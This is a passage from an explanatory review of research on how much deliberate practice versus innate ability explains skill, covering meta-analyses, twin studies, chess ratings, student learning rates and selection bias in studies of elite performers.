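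Some of these exclusions are clearly right. One study in the original review had counted nursing students' hours in lectures and seminars as practice. But the 29% comes from only 14 correlations, and its margin of error runs from about 19% to 40%. Ericsson and Harwell also chose their rules after the results were public. Seven of the eight correlations they classed as true deliberate practice came from studies Ericsson had rejected in 2014.

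Their results don't show that teachers matter much either. The average correlation with performance was 0.56 for practice guided by a teacher and 0.51 for practice without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Eight studies recorded naive practice, which means simply doing the activity. In those studies, naive practice correlated 0.39 with performance, compared with 0.51 for more focused practice. Focused practice is probably better, but hours of naive practice also predicted performance fairly well.

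In 2018, Miller and colleagues sorted the 88 studies by whether each one reported measuring deliberate practice in its methods section. The average correlation was 0.40 in the 70 studies that did and 0.21 in the other 18. They argued that 0.40 is large compared with other effects that researchers take seriously. It falls between medium (0.3) and large (0.5) on a common scale in psychology, and it is stronger than the link between cognitive ability and chess skill.

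Hambrick and Macnamara replied in *More confusion about deliberate practice* that the sorting didn't follow Miller's own rule. For example, one chess study passed although its authors had said they were not measuring deliberate practice. All 18 studies that failed were about education, where correlations were already weak, so we learn little about definitions from the reanalysis. The two sides barely disagree about the number itself. The corrected average correlation in the 2014 review is 0.38, which is large, as Miller and colleagues say, but leaves most of the variance unexplained, as Macnamara's team stress.

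The choice of studies raises the share of variance in performance that practice explains from 14% to 29%, and the assumption about memory can then roughly double it to 61%. Practice matters whichever choices are made, but even 61% leaves a substantial part of the differences between performers unexplained.

### The figure for professions

Capability thresholds are about professional skills such as laboratory work, so the most relevant result in the 2014 review is the 1% figure for professions. At face value, it suggests that practice hardly matters at work. If that were true of laboratory skills, a novice's lack of practice would do little to prevent misuse.

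The figure is based on seven correlations from 321 people in four occupations: programming computers, flying military aircraft, refereeing soccer and selling insurance. The reviewers counted professional musicians under music and professional athletes under sports. One study of soccer referees supplied three of the seven correlations, including the lowest of the 157 in the review.

A small sample can't be the whole explanation, though. The average correlation in the original figures was 0.05, and the reported significance level implies a margin of error from roughly −0.15 to 0.25. Even a correlation of 0.25 would explain only about 6% of the variance, far less than in music or games.

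Poor measurement is a more likely explanation. Ericsson and Harwell report that the researchers who studied the referees said most of the practice hours were not relevant to making accurate calls. If people practice one thing and researchers test another, the correlation should be weak.

The insurance study measured performance by sales. Hambrick and colleagues report that sales correlated 0.13 with accumulated deliberate practice, 0.21 with current practice and 0.37 with the number of cases an agent handled. They take this as evidence that ordinary work can matter more than deliberate practice. But an agent who handles more cases has more chances to make a sale, so the 0.37 correlation may have little to do with skill. Sales presumably also depend on an agent's territory and clients, which would make them a noisy measure of skill.

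Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald suggest two more reasons for the low figure. Deliberate practice is harder to define in a profession than in music, and people start a job with different amounts of expertise, so they need different amounts of further practice to reach the same level. Someone who learned to program as a teenager may report few hours of practice since being hired and still outperform colleagues who report more.

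The effect of practice could also depend on how predictable the task is. Across the whole review, practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities, such as running, and 4% in unpredictable ones, such as handling an in-flight emergency. Carrying out a routine laboratory procedure may be closer to the predictable end, but working out why it has failed probably isn't. The review doesn't test this, because none of the four occupations involved laboratory work.

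Ericsson and Harwell excluded all seven correlations from their reanalysis. Many professionals may do little but naive practice after they qualify. If so, a low correlation could mean that few people practice in the relevant sense, rather than that practice wouldn't help them.

Older evidence suggests that experienced workers can still improve a great deal. Ericsson and colleagues describe typesetters with around ten years in the trade whose performance rose by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks, after their employer introduced a bonus for better work. Some of that gain surely came from extra effort rather than new skill, but ten years on the job had not brought them to their limit. When working professionals are used as an expert baseline, their ordinary performance may therefore be well below what they could achieve with training or a better incentive.

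So the professions figure is better evidence of poor measurement than of practice being unimportant. It comes only from people who already had the job, so it can't support a claim that novices could do without years of bench work. It also doesn't support the claim that practice accounts for most of the difference between professionals.

### What recalled hours cannot show about cause

Ericsson and colleagues acknowledged that their violin study showed only that practice is related to performance. They also say that parents typically arrange lessons after a child shows some promise, which suggests that skill can lead to practice. They doubted that early promise reflects innate talent, but the violinists' recalled hours of practice can't show whether it does. The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected in 1996 that practice may just be a stand-in for ability, because people who do poorly tend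 to quit. Twin studies have since found that the inclination to practice music is partly heritable.

Another factor may also drive both practice and skill. In one chess study, players who had worked with a coach had higher ratings, but they had also spent more time studying alone, and coaching had no separate benefit once the researchers accounted for that. The link between practice and skill could have the same problem, because people who practice more may also have supportive parents, money or enthusiasm that the researchers didn't measure.

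Estimates of past practice also depend on memory, and nobody can check them afterwards. Ericsson and Harwell cite a study in which athletes gave estimates on two occasions that were consistent only for the most recent five years. Successful players may exaggerate their hours, though Ericsson and colleagues expected the best violinists, if anything, to underreport theirs so that they would seem naturally gifted.

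Records that people keep at the time avoid this problem and give lower figures. Before it was corrected, the 2014 review found that practice explained 20% of the variance in performance in studies that used interviews, 12% in those that used questionnaires and 5% in those that used logs. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald suspect that better measurement would weaken the link further. They may be right, but the studies that used logs could also differ in other ways, such as which skills they covered.

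Even a perfect practice log would record only how long someone practiced. Researchers filmed children aged 7 to 9 practicing music alone. The children played each piece through a few times, didn't notice their mistakes and hardly improved. Another hour of the same practice would have done little for them, while an hour with a good teacher might have done a lot, but either would add one hour to their lifetime total.

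The most direct test is to give some people training and compare them with others who don't get it. The 2014 review left out such studies because it examined how much people differ in the practice they have accumulated.

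## Ability tests, twin studies and rates of learning

Counting past hours of practice can't show whether people differed before they started. Researchers have looked for aptitude directly by giving performers ability tests, comparing identical twins who practiced different amounts, and following learners as they improved.

### Ability and chess skill

In a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Ericsson and two co-authors wrote that IQ does not correlate with expert performance in fields such as chess, music, sports and medicine. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies of chess with 1,779 participants. Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), knowledge gained through experience, short-term memory and processing speed each correlated with chess skill at between 0.22 and 0.25, which explains about 6%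 of the variance. The correlation was higher for numerical ability, at 0.35, and lower for visuospatial ability, which many people associate with chess, at 0.13.

Full-scale IQ tests had an average correlation of just 0.10, which could easily be chance. That average comes from six results, and one of them, a correlation of −0.51 in a group of elite young players, pulled it down. Without that group, the average is 0.24, the same as for the separate abilities.

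Ability correlates with chess skill, but not strongly. In the five studies that reported full-scale IQ, players averaged 120.5, well above the general population's 100, with about as much spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about one player in twelve was below 100. People with higher scores may be more attracted to chess or more likely to stay with it, and either would leave researchers few players of ordinary ability to study.

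### Can training get around the limits of ability?

Ericsson also made a more careful claim, which psychologists call the limits-circumvention hypothesis. It holds that training builds skills specific to a field, and that people gradually rely more on these skills and less on general abilities. A chess beginner must hold several possible moves in memory and reason through each. A master recognizes the pattern and knows which moves are worth considering, so a better memory or faster reasoning should help less. If the hypothesis is right, general ability predicts who does well early on, but the correlation shrinks with training and may disappear among experts.

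The chess results appear to fit this, but they may have other explanations. Burgoyne and colleagues found that fluid reasoning correlated 0.32 with skill among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. All the adults were ranked and most of the children were not, so age could explain the drop. Researchers also measured ranked players by their tournament ratings and nearly all the unranked ones by a chess test, a set of puzzles solved in one sitting. That format is much like a reasoning test, which alone might raise the correlation among unranked players.

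Range restriction could also explain the drop. Ratings in the ranked samples had an average standard deviation of 148 points, while the rating system was designed for 200. Using 200 as the comparison, the correction formula given earlier raises the 0.14 to only about 0.19. Using the German federation's standard deviation of 389 raises it to about 0.35, so the whole drop could come from studying players who are too similar in skill. Verbal ability showed no drop, correlating 0.18 with skill in ranked samples and 0.17 in unranked ones.

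Better support comes from geology. In 2012 Hambrick and several co-authors asked people whose experience varied widely to work out the structure of the bedrock in an area of Montana. Visuospatial ability predicted performance among people who knew little geology, but not among those who knew a lot.

Meinz and Hambrick (2010), in *Deliberate Practice Is Necessary but Not Sufficient to Explain Individual Differences*, tested 57 pianists on sight-reading, which means playing a piece from a score one has never seen. The pianists had practiced for between 260 and more than 31,000 hours, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Psychologists Defend The Importance Of General Abilities*. Practice explained nearly half of the variance in sight-reading. Working memory capacity, the ability to store and process information at the same time, improved the prediction further, and Meinz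 and Hambrick found no sign that its benefit shrank with practice.

With 57 people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate decline. Memory Key, a website about memory research, describes an earlier study of 52 accomplished pianists in which working memory had no effect on sight-reading. That fits the hypothesis, but range restriction could again explain the result, since all the pianists were good.

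Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that whether training reduces the role of ability depends on the task, which seems the most plausible reading. Chess positions contain familiar patterns, and a player usually has time to use them, whereas a sight-reader has to play new notes at the speed of the music. If they are right, training should reduce the role of ability in a laboratory procedure that someone repeats many times, but reduce it less in working out why the procedure failed.

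Researchers have also argued over whether ability matters less as workers gain experience. Ericsson and colleagues cited evidence in 1993 that it does. Burgoyne and colleagues cite studies by Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and others in which the correlation between general mental ability and job performance held steady.

The size of that correlation is now in doubt as well. For decades personnel psychologists used a figure of about 0.5, which included a large correction for range restriction. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that the correction was too big. Most of the underlying studies had tested people who already held the job and had not been hired on the basis of the test, so their range of scores was probably not very restricted. With the revised estimate of 0.31, test scores explain about 10% of the variance in job performance instead of 26%. Some personnel psychologists think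 the new correction is too small, but test scores leave most of the differences in workers' performance unexplained under either estimate.

### Twins who practiced different amounts

Identical twins have the same genes and usually grow up in the same home. Suppose one twin has practiced the piano for 5,000 hours and the other for 500. If practice improves skill, the first twin should score higher. If practice and skill are correlated in the population only because the same genes or parents influence both, the twins should score about the same.

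Researchers also compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike on some trait, genes probably contribute to it. Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait that genetic differences account for. Like other shares of variance, it describes a particular group and doesn't limit what anyone can learn.

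*Practice Does Not Make Perfect* (Mosing, Madison and colleagues, 2014), the best-known twin study of practice, used data from 10,500 Swedish twins. Hours of music practice had correlations of 0.18 to 0.36 with scores on tests of musical ability. But when identical twins had practiced different amounts, the twin with more practice did no better on the tests. Practice was 40% to 70% heritable. *The genetics of music accomplishment* (Hambrick and Tucker-Drob, 2014) also found a genetic influence on practice, in more than 800 pairs of twins.

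The tests behind this result did not involve playing music. *Testing the Deliberate Practice Theory* (Mosing, Verweij and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts. In one, people heard two tones and judged whether the second was higher or lower. In another, they heard two short melodies and picked out the note that had changed. In the third, they decided whether two rhythms were the same. People can do these tasks without ever having played an instrument, and 39% of the men and 21% of the women in the 2024 sample had never played one or actively sung.

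The twin comparison suggests that practice does little for the ability to hear small differences between sounds. People obviously need practice to learn to play a violin concerto, but the comparison didn't test playing. Scores on the listening test explained 19% of the variance in musical achievement, so the two are related but far from the same. Mosing told Live Science, in *Is Musical Talent Rooted in Genes?*, that innate ability should not be seen in a deterministic way.

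Errors in remembered practice also distort a twin comparison more than an ordinary correlation. Identical twins in the 2024 sample, which came from the same survey, reported fairly similar amounts of practice, with a correlation of about 0.66. The real difference between two twins is therefore often small, but the measured difference includes both twins' memory errors. If reported practice has a reliability of 0.8 and the errors are independent, only about 41% of the variance in the differences between twins is real. If the reliability is 0.7, only about 12% is real, and an effect of practice would look about an eighth of its true size. The finding of no difference is good evidence against a large effect of practice on listening ability only if people remembered their practice well.

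Mosing and colleagues used the newer analysis to test the circumvention hypothesis, which predicts that genetic differences matter less among people who have practiced more, because training gets around genetic limits. In 6,471 twins, including 1,302 complete pairs, genes accounted for about 50% of the variance in listening scores overall. Scores varied less among people who had practiced more, but the genetic part of the variance stayed roughly constant, so its share of the total rose.

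That counts against the hypothesis, though less strongly than the rising share might suggest. The share rose mainly because the other sources of variance, including measurement error, shrank. Mosing and colleagues detected no change in the genetic part, but their study had less power to detect one. Those who had ever played or sung averaged only about 3,500 to 3,900 hours of practice, fewer than the good violinists in Berlin had accumulated by 18. Testing a hypothesis about experts requires more people with expert levels of training.

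Genes could also affect how much people gain from practice, as in the interaction model described earlier. In *Gene-environment interaction in expertise acquisition*, Wesseldijk and colleagues estimated people's genetic predisposition for cognitive ability using polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. Music practice was associated with a larger gain in musical achievement among people with higher scores. This could be because more able people learn faster, or because they have better teachers or practice more sensibly.

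### How long it takes to become a chess master

The time needed to reach a fixed standard varied widely in the Buenos Aires chess study mentioned earlier. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, surveyed 104 players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, and used old rating lists to find out when each one reached master level. The 34 masters with usable data had needed an average of 11,053 hours of study and play. Their total hours varied almost eightfold, while their hours of solitary study, which is closer to what Ericsson meant by deliberate practice, varied 22-fold, from 728 to 16,120. Some players had spent more than 25,000 hours in total without becoming masters.

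These ratios compare the two most extreme people in a small group, so they exaggerate how much typical players differ. The standard deviation was 5,538 hours, and if the hours roughly follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the masters needed between 5,500 and 16,600 hours, a threefold range. Some of that range must come from faulty memory, but the average leaves out players who never became masters, and including them would widen the spread.

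Practice clearly helped. In Gobet and Campitelli's analysis, players who had spent ten times as many hours playing and studying with others were rated 243 points higher, or about 73 points for each doubling of hours. Those 73 points are a third of a standard deviation in their sample, somewhat less than the 0.45 standard deviations in the worked example. Players who had ever had a coach were rated 168 points higher than others with the same amount of group practice.

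The age at which players started serious play mattered too, even after Gobet and Campitelli accounted for total practice. About 24% of those who started by age 12 reached international level, compared with 2% of those who started later. The relative gap was much smaller at a rating of 2000, which Gobet and Campitelli call national level and which 76% of the early starters and 55% of the late starters reached. A late start therefore seems to be a serious handicap for reaching international level but a fairly mild one for becoming a good player.

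An early start may also reflect something else, such as keen parents or early promise. *Why Is an Early Start of Training Related to Musical Skills* found that identical twins who began music lessons earlier than their co-twins had no better musical aptitude as adults. But the twins started only about a year and a half apart on average, and the researchers again measured listening rather than playing.

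The faster players may have had better coaches, stronger opponents or better study habits, so this evidence doesn't show that aptitude is why others needed so many more hours. To isolate the learner's contribution, researchers need to give everyone similar instruction and record each attempt.

### Do students learn at the same rate?

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues came close to doing that in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023). They analyzed 1.3 million answers from 6,946 students who used online practice systems in math, science and language courses, from late elementary school to college. The systems corrected mistakes immediately and offered explanations.

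They first divided each course into small pieces of knowledge. To work out 30 − 2 × 8, for example, a student has to know that multiplication comes first, and has to be able to multiply and subtract. Koedinger and colleagues treated these as separate skills and counted how many times each student had practiced each one. They then fitted a model in which every student has a starting level and a learning rate:

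log odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

The log odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The starting level and the learning rate also depend on how hard the skill is.

Even after lectures and readings, a typical student began at about 65% correct and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%, the researchers' standard for mastery. The table shows how many attempts students at different points in the class needed. In the middle column, students differ only in where they start, and in the last column, only in how fast they learn.

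| Percentile of students | Attempts needed, by starting level | Attempts needed, by learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25th | 13.1 | 7.9 |
| 50th | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 75th | 3.7 | 6.9 |

Koedinger and colleagues looked for fast learners and were surprised to find that students differed little in how fast they learned. Slow learners needed only one more attempt than fast learners, while students with a low starting level needed more than three times as many attempts as those with a high one. The researchers suggest that students start at different levels mainly because some have had more chances to learn the material before.

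Two later analyses found much the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, used data from more than 15,000 students. All three work at Carnegie Learning, an educational software company, so they have a commercial interest in the result. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) examined 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students' prior preparation in math was strongly related to what they knew at the start but hardly at all to how fast they improved. Learning college chemistry is closer to a technical novice's situation than learning school arithmetic is.

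### Problems with the finding

The model may miss some fast learning. Skycak points out in *Critique of Paper* that students receive a lesson before they practice, and that the model counts whatever they learn from it as starting knowledge. For example, two students might know nothing about a topic before the lesson. One understands most of it and starts practice at 75%, while the other understands little and starts at 55%. If they then improve at the same rate, the model estimates the same learning rate for both. Koedinger and colleagues attribute differences in starting knowledge to earlier learning opportunities, and they may often be right. But without a test before the lesson, the data can't show which explanation is correct.

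The estimates also depend on which attempts go into the model. For *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) obtained 26 of the 27 datasets and reproduced the original results. They then kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets that allowed this comparison, the estimated spread in starting levels barely changed, but the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%.

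One likely reason is that people improve quickly at first and then level off, while the model fits a straight line. If a student makes 100 attempts, the line mostly reflects the plateau and hides how fast they learned at the start. Many of the systems also move students on once they have mastered a skill, so the longest records tend to come from those who are struggling. In one dataset, 16% of the practice sequences supplied 80% of the data. Lee and colleagues don't decide between these explanations. Short records are also noisier, so the higher estimates they give aren't necessarily right.

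Whether students' learning rates count as "similar" also depends on the comparison. Using all the data, Lee and colleagues found a typical learning rate of about 0.088 and a standard deviation between students of about 0.025. Both figures are medians across datasets, so combining them gives only a rough estimate, but they imply that a student one standard deviation above average improves about 1.8 times as much per attempt as a student one standard deviation below. With only the first ten attempts, the ratio is about 2.5. These nontrivial differences look small in the original study partly because students differ so much more in where they start, and partly because the study's method pulls uncertain estimates for individual students toward the average.

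The evidence still supports the weaker claim that, with good instruction and immediate feedback, students differ less in how fast they learn a small skill than in what they already know. Koedinger and colleagues go much further, writing that anyone with favorable conditions and enough practice will master advanced calculus. But their students had met the requirements for their courses, and the standard was 80% accuracy on small steps. According to KQED's *A group of scientists set out to study quick learners*, Koedinger himself thinks that students probably do learn at different paces with pencil and paper, where they have less guidance.

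### From small lessons to whole skills

Some chess players can need several times as many hours as others to become masters even if students each need about seven attempts to learn a small skill. Learning rate, as Koedinger and colleagues use the term, is only one of the things that determine how long a whole skill takes to learn.

In an invented example, one learner needs 14% more attempts than another to learn each small skill, about the difference between the slow and fast learners in the table. She also has less background, so she has 50% more small skills to learn. She has no coach, and gets useful feedback on only half as many attempts per hour. She forgets more between sessions, and relearning adds 50% to her hours. Together, these differences mean she needs about five times as many hours (1.14 × 1.5 × 2 × 1.5), although her learning rate for each skill is nearly the same.

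The online systems remove most of these differences because their designers have already identified the small skills, put them in order and written feedback for each mistake. A chess player has to discover which weakness is losing them games, and may spend years practicing the wrong thing. People who are better at diagnosing their own mistakes will improve faster, even if everyone would learn equally fast once they knew what to work on.

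Whole skills also require people to apply what they have learned in new situations, which psychologists call transfer. LaFollette, Frank, Burgoyne and Macnamara (2026), in *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, attribute transfer to the person as well as the task and earlier experience. Two students who have mastered the same exercises may therefore differ in how well they handle an unfamiliar problem.

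How much practice someone needs also depends on the standard they must reach. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and fails if any one goes wrong. Someone who gets each step right 80% of the time, independently, will complete the procedure about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, they will complete it about 82% of the time. If progress follows the model's straight line, a typical student who starts at 65% needs about eight attempts to reach 80% but about 44 to reach 99%. Reaching 99% may take even more, because learning curves flatten. Becoming a chess master is harder still, because ratings depend on beating other people who are also practicing.

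### Ordinary ability and professional competence

None of these researchers trained people of ordinary ability to a professional standard, so the evidence on whether it can be done is indirect. The correlations suggest that ability affects the odds of success but doesn't determine the outcome. If ability correlates 0.3 with final skill, a learner whose ability is one standard deviation below the group's average still has about a 38% chance of finishing in the upper half of the group. With a correlation of 0.57, roughly what the Rubik's Cube study found for novices who all got the same training, the chance is about 24%. Professional competence usually doesn't require reaching the upper half, since half of all trained professionals are in the lower half of their field.

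A motivated person of ordinary ability can therefore probably become competent at most professional tasks that people know how to teach. They may need two or three times as long as the fastest learners, and many would give up before then. The case is strongest for procedures that stay the same each time and where mistakes show up quickly, because students improved at the most similar rates under those conditions. It is weaker for diagnosing unfamiliar problems, where ability may keep mattering after years of practice, and weaker still for people who have to teach themselves. Some chess players weren't masters after 25,000 hours, so even that much practice doesn't guarantee a standard well above ordinary competence.

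## Records of world-class performers

Research on practice and ability has mostly sampled students, club players and ordinary professionals. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) combines 19 datasets on 34,839 top adult performers in science, music, chess, sport and other fields. Ericsson's critics Hambrick and Macnamara are among its coauthors.

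The total overstates the strength of the evidence. About three-quarters of these people seem to come from one study of career "hot streaks", which covered 20,040 scientists, 4,377 film directors and 2,016 artists. To be included, a scientist needed 20 papers and a career of at least ten years, a much lower bar than a Nobel Prize. The main results come from much smaller groups.

### Early stars and later stars

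Of the athletes who compete internationally as juniors, 82% never do so as seniors. Of those who compete internationally as seniors, 72% had not done so as juniors. Güllich and colleagues combine the two figures by calculating what share of all these athletes competed internationally at both levels. For every 100 junior internationals, 18 become senior internationals, alongside about 46 athletes who had not been junior internationals. That makes 146 athletes, of whom about 12% competed at both levels.

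In this sense, early and later top performers are "nearly 90% different" people. The review gives similar figures for the world's top ten under-14 and adult chess players, and for top school and university students.

The measure makes the overlap look small. If half the people on each list were also on the other, the lists would still count as 67% different. The review also finds that the top 1% of children on ability tests and the top 5% of earners in their thirties are 99% different. But there are five times as many top earners as top scorers, so the two groups would be 80% different even if every top scorer became a top earner.

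The overlap also varies by sport and sex. *Relative age effect and development pathways in French basketball* found that about 72% of senior women and 38% of senior men had come through the under-18 category. In the review, by comparison, 28% of senior internationals had been junior internationals.

Güllich and colleagues also report that junior internationals are about 49 times as likely as other young athletes to become senior internationals. The two findings are compatible because so few young athletes are junior internationals. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 are. With the percentages above, 180 of them become senior internationals, and so do about 460 of the other 99,000. The junior internationals have an 18% chance and the others have less than 0.5%, but the others still supply most of the senior internationals. (The 49 is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance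 of failure. In this example the ratio of odds is 47, and the ratio of chances is about 39.)

Even if early and adult performance were fairly strongly linked, the top performers in childhood and adulthood would mostly be different people. *Why the tails come apart* points out that elite tennis players serve very fast, but the players with the fastest serves ever recorded were not the very best of their time. If early and adult performance both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.6, the top 1% of children and the top 1% of adults are about 90% different people. The figure in the review is therefore no reason to think early performance is a poor predictor.

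### Slow starters among the very best

More surprisingly, the very best adults tended to have weaker early records than those just below them. A group of 508 future world-class athletes performed worse on average at age 14 than 420 athletes who later reached only national class. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had lower citation rankings early on than nominees who never won.

In chess, players who reached the world's top three were rated 48 points higher at their peak than those who ranked fourth to tenth, but 62 points lower at age 14. The first group had only 15 players and the second had 9. If we assume that ratings at 14 had a standard deviation of 150 points, the margin of error would be about 130 points either way, so the 62-point difference could easily be chance.

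World-class athletes had also practiced their main sport less, and other sports more, than national-class athletes. On average, they had taken part in two other sports over nine years. The review measures such differences in standard deviations (Cohen's d). A d of 0.5 means the average person in the higher group is above about 69% of the lower group. For practice in other disciplines, d was 0.51 in sport, 0.58 in science and 0.39 in music. For slower early progress, d ranged from 0.41 to 0.56.

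These similar numbers cover different activities. The scientists' "multidisciplinary practice" includes hobbies and jobs outside science. The music result comes from 911 operas by 59 composers. Operas did better when their composers had written more music across all genres, and worse when their composers had already written many operas of the same kind. This result is about composing, so it isn't evidence on whether a violinist should also learn the flute.

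Güllich and colleagues suggest three explanations for the pattern. People who try several disciplines may be more likely to find the one that suits them best. Varied experience may make them better learners. They may also be less likely to get injured, burn out or get stuck in something they no longer enjoy. The review advises coaches to give up some weekly sessions in the main discipline so that young people can practice others, and it calls early top performance "not a sensible selection criterion" for elite programs.

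### The selection objection

Critics soon argued that the pattern could result from who was compared. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether the researchers were "conditioning on a collider", and noted that short players seem to do well in today's NBA. A collider is something influenced by two other factors, and in this case it is success. Short people rarely reach the NBA, so those who do must be exceptionally good in other ways. Comparing only NBA players could therefore make height look like a disadvantage.

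This is a form of Berkson's paradox, in which selecting people by a result creates a relationship between its causes. Downey's example in *Jumping to Conclusions* is height and jumping ability, which he describes as unrelated in the general population. Competitive volleyball players usually need at least one of the two, so the shorter players tend to be the better jumpers.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose 900 children have an early skill score of 1, 2 or 3 and later improve by 1, 2 or 3 points, with 100 children in each of the nine combinations. Early skill has no relationship with later improvement. Now look only at the 300 who reach a total of at least 5:

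- 100 started at 2 and improved by 3.
- 100 started at 3 and improved by 2.
- 100 started at 3 and improved by 3.

Among these successful adults, those who started at 2 improved by 3 points, while those who started at 3 improved by an average of 2.5. Starting higher did not limit later improvement, although these figures make it seem that way.

But this doesn't reproduce the review's main result. The best 100 adults, with a total of 6, all started at 3, higher than the average start of 2.5 among the 200 just below them. Selecting only high-performing adults can make two helpful factors negatively correlated within that group without making either look harmful to performance.

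Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes Michel Nivard, who argued that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that the negative slope among the elite is "the mechanical consequence of selection". A reader's comment on The Common Reader's *High performers are late bloomers* suggests what else has to be true for the relationship to reverse. If both early and adult performance help people get into the elite sample, anyone in it with a weak early record must have a strong adult one. Both might help people win scientific honors, which can reward a whole career. This explanation fits athletes less well, because the review classed them as national or world class by their adult results.

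Selection can still reverse the relationship among athletes if early success helps people become very good more than it helps them become the best. The table gives an invented example with 10,000 young athletes.

| Young athletes | Reach neither level | Reach national class only | Reach world class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 early stars | 798 | 200 | 2 |
| 9,000 others | 8,811 | 180 | 9 |

Early stars are twice as likely as the others to become world class, but ten times as likely to reach national class and stop there, so they make up 53% of the national-class adults and only 18% of the world-class ones. A researcher who compared only those two groups would conclude that early success was a handicap, even though it doubled people's chances of reaching the top. Practice could follow the same pattern if extra hours in the main sport turn many people into national-class athletes and a few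 into world-class ones.

Güllich and colleagues considered two statistical explanations, range restriction and regression to the mean (the tendency for extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones). They rejected both because the relationships were negative rather than just weak. But selection can make a relationship negative, so their argument doesn't rule it out. The main text of the review doesn't discuss this effect, known as Berkson's paradox.

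### How far the objection reaches

*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, tested the objection with simulations and with records of chess players and athletes over time. It found that selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of a helpful factor. The results depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined "elite".

The objection undermines the advice to practice the main discipline less, because a comparison of world-class and national-class adults leaves out everyone who reached neither level, however much they practiced. Early breadth may still help, but this comparison can't show that it does. The review's descriptive results still hold. Most senior internationals were not junior internationals, so a program that admits only the top juniors will miss most of them.

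A better test starts with young people and follows them over time. *From Youth Basketball to the NBA* (Güllich, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 627 top-ranked American high school players in 2018 and 2019. Forty of them had signed an NBA contract by age 22. The researchers matched each of the forty with a player who had not signed one but who played the same position and was similar in age and national ranking.

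The future NBA players were more likely to have taken part in other organized sports (90%, compared with 52.5% of the others). They also started to focus only on basketball later, at an average age of 12.9 rather than 9.6, and played less basketball in the year of the survey. A quarter of them reported a severe basketball injury from age 14 on, compared with nearly half of the others.

This design avoids choosing people by their adult success, but matching them on ranking creates a similar problem. If two 17-year-olds are equally good and one has played much less basketball, that player has probably learned faster or has some physical advantage. He may go further for that reason, and the other sports may have contributed nothing. The matching was also rough, because in 35 of the 40 pairs both players just ranked somewhere in the national top 50. Many of the future NBA players may therefore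 already have been better than their matches. Two of the researchers also work for the NBA, whose youth guidelines recommend playing several sports.

The injury result is more plausibly a direct benefit of breadth, since playing less basketball means fewer chances to get hurt playing it. But to separate the effect of breadth from that of ability, researchers would need to measure skill before the children specialized, and preferably change how some of them trained.

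### How unequal performance is at the top

Güllich and colleagues describe the pattern among the very best performers as "qualitatively different" from the pattern among lower-level performers. Examining the distribution of performance is one way to check whether top performers are a separate kind of person.

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) tested whether performance in each of 198 samples, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, was closer to a bell curve or a power law. In a power law, each doubling of the level cuts the number of people above it by the same factor. For example, if one researcher in 10 has at least 4 articles and one in 40 has at least 8, then one in 160 has at least 16. A bell curve falls much faster, so it leaves almost nobody far above the average.

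The power law fit better than a bell curve in all 54 academic fields. In agriculture, 25,006 researchers published in five leading journals over nine and a half years. A bell curve with the same average and spread would put about 35 of them above 9.5 articles, but 460 had 10 or more. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, a bell curve predicts that 5 would have more than 10 nominations, but 64 did. The pattern was less consistent in politics, where the power law fit better in 31 of 42 samples.

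According to Marritt's *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, the key demonstration in a 2014 critique by Joel Beck, Alexander Beatty and Paul Sackett was to sample only the upper tail of a bell curve. Such a sample is lopsided even when the whole population is not. Of the people more than two standard deviations above average, about 73% are between 2 and 2.5 standard deviations above it, and a few are much further above. O'Boyle and Aguinis's samples have this problem because they included only researchers who had published in a leading journal and entertainers who had been nominated for an award.

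The criticism is right about the samples, but it probably can't explain all of the inequality. Suppose the number of agriculture researchers fell by the same proportion with each additional article, which is a slower decline than in the tail of a bell curve. With the actual average of 1.91 articles, only about 30 researchers would have 10 or more, but the real number is about 15 times that.

But output is an imperfect measure of skill. Every co-author got full credit for an article, so the head of a large laboratory could get credit for many. For politicians, performance meant the number of elections won or the time served, which depends partly on having a safe seat. Small differences in skill can also compound into large differences in output. If a project has eight steps and one researcher is 10% more productive than a colleague at each, she will produce about 2.1 times as much (1.1⁸).

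The best performers therefore look more like the end of a continuum than a different kind of person. A power law has the same shape at the top as lower down, with no break where a separate group begins. Güllich and colleagues also acknowledge that many world-class adults practiced their own discipline a great deal and were already better than most of their peers when young. In both respects they resemble the people just below them more than they resemble everyone else. A smooth curve can't prove that everyone on it got there in the same way, but so far the evidence for a separate route to the top comes mostly from comparisons that selection could distort.

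### From working professionals to the world's best

Even if skill is continuous, studies of working professionals provide little evidence about the few people at the top. A random sample of 100 professionals has about a 1% chance of including anyone from the top one in 10,000. Applying the study's averages to top performers therefore requires assuming that the same relationships hold far outside the data.

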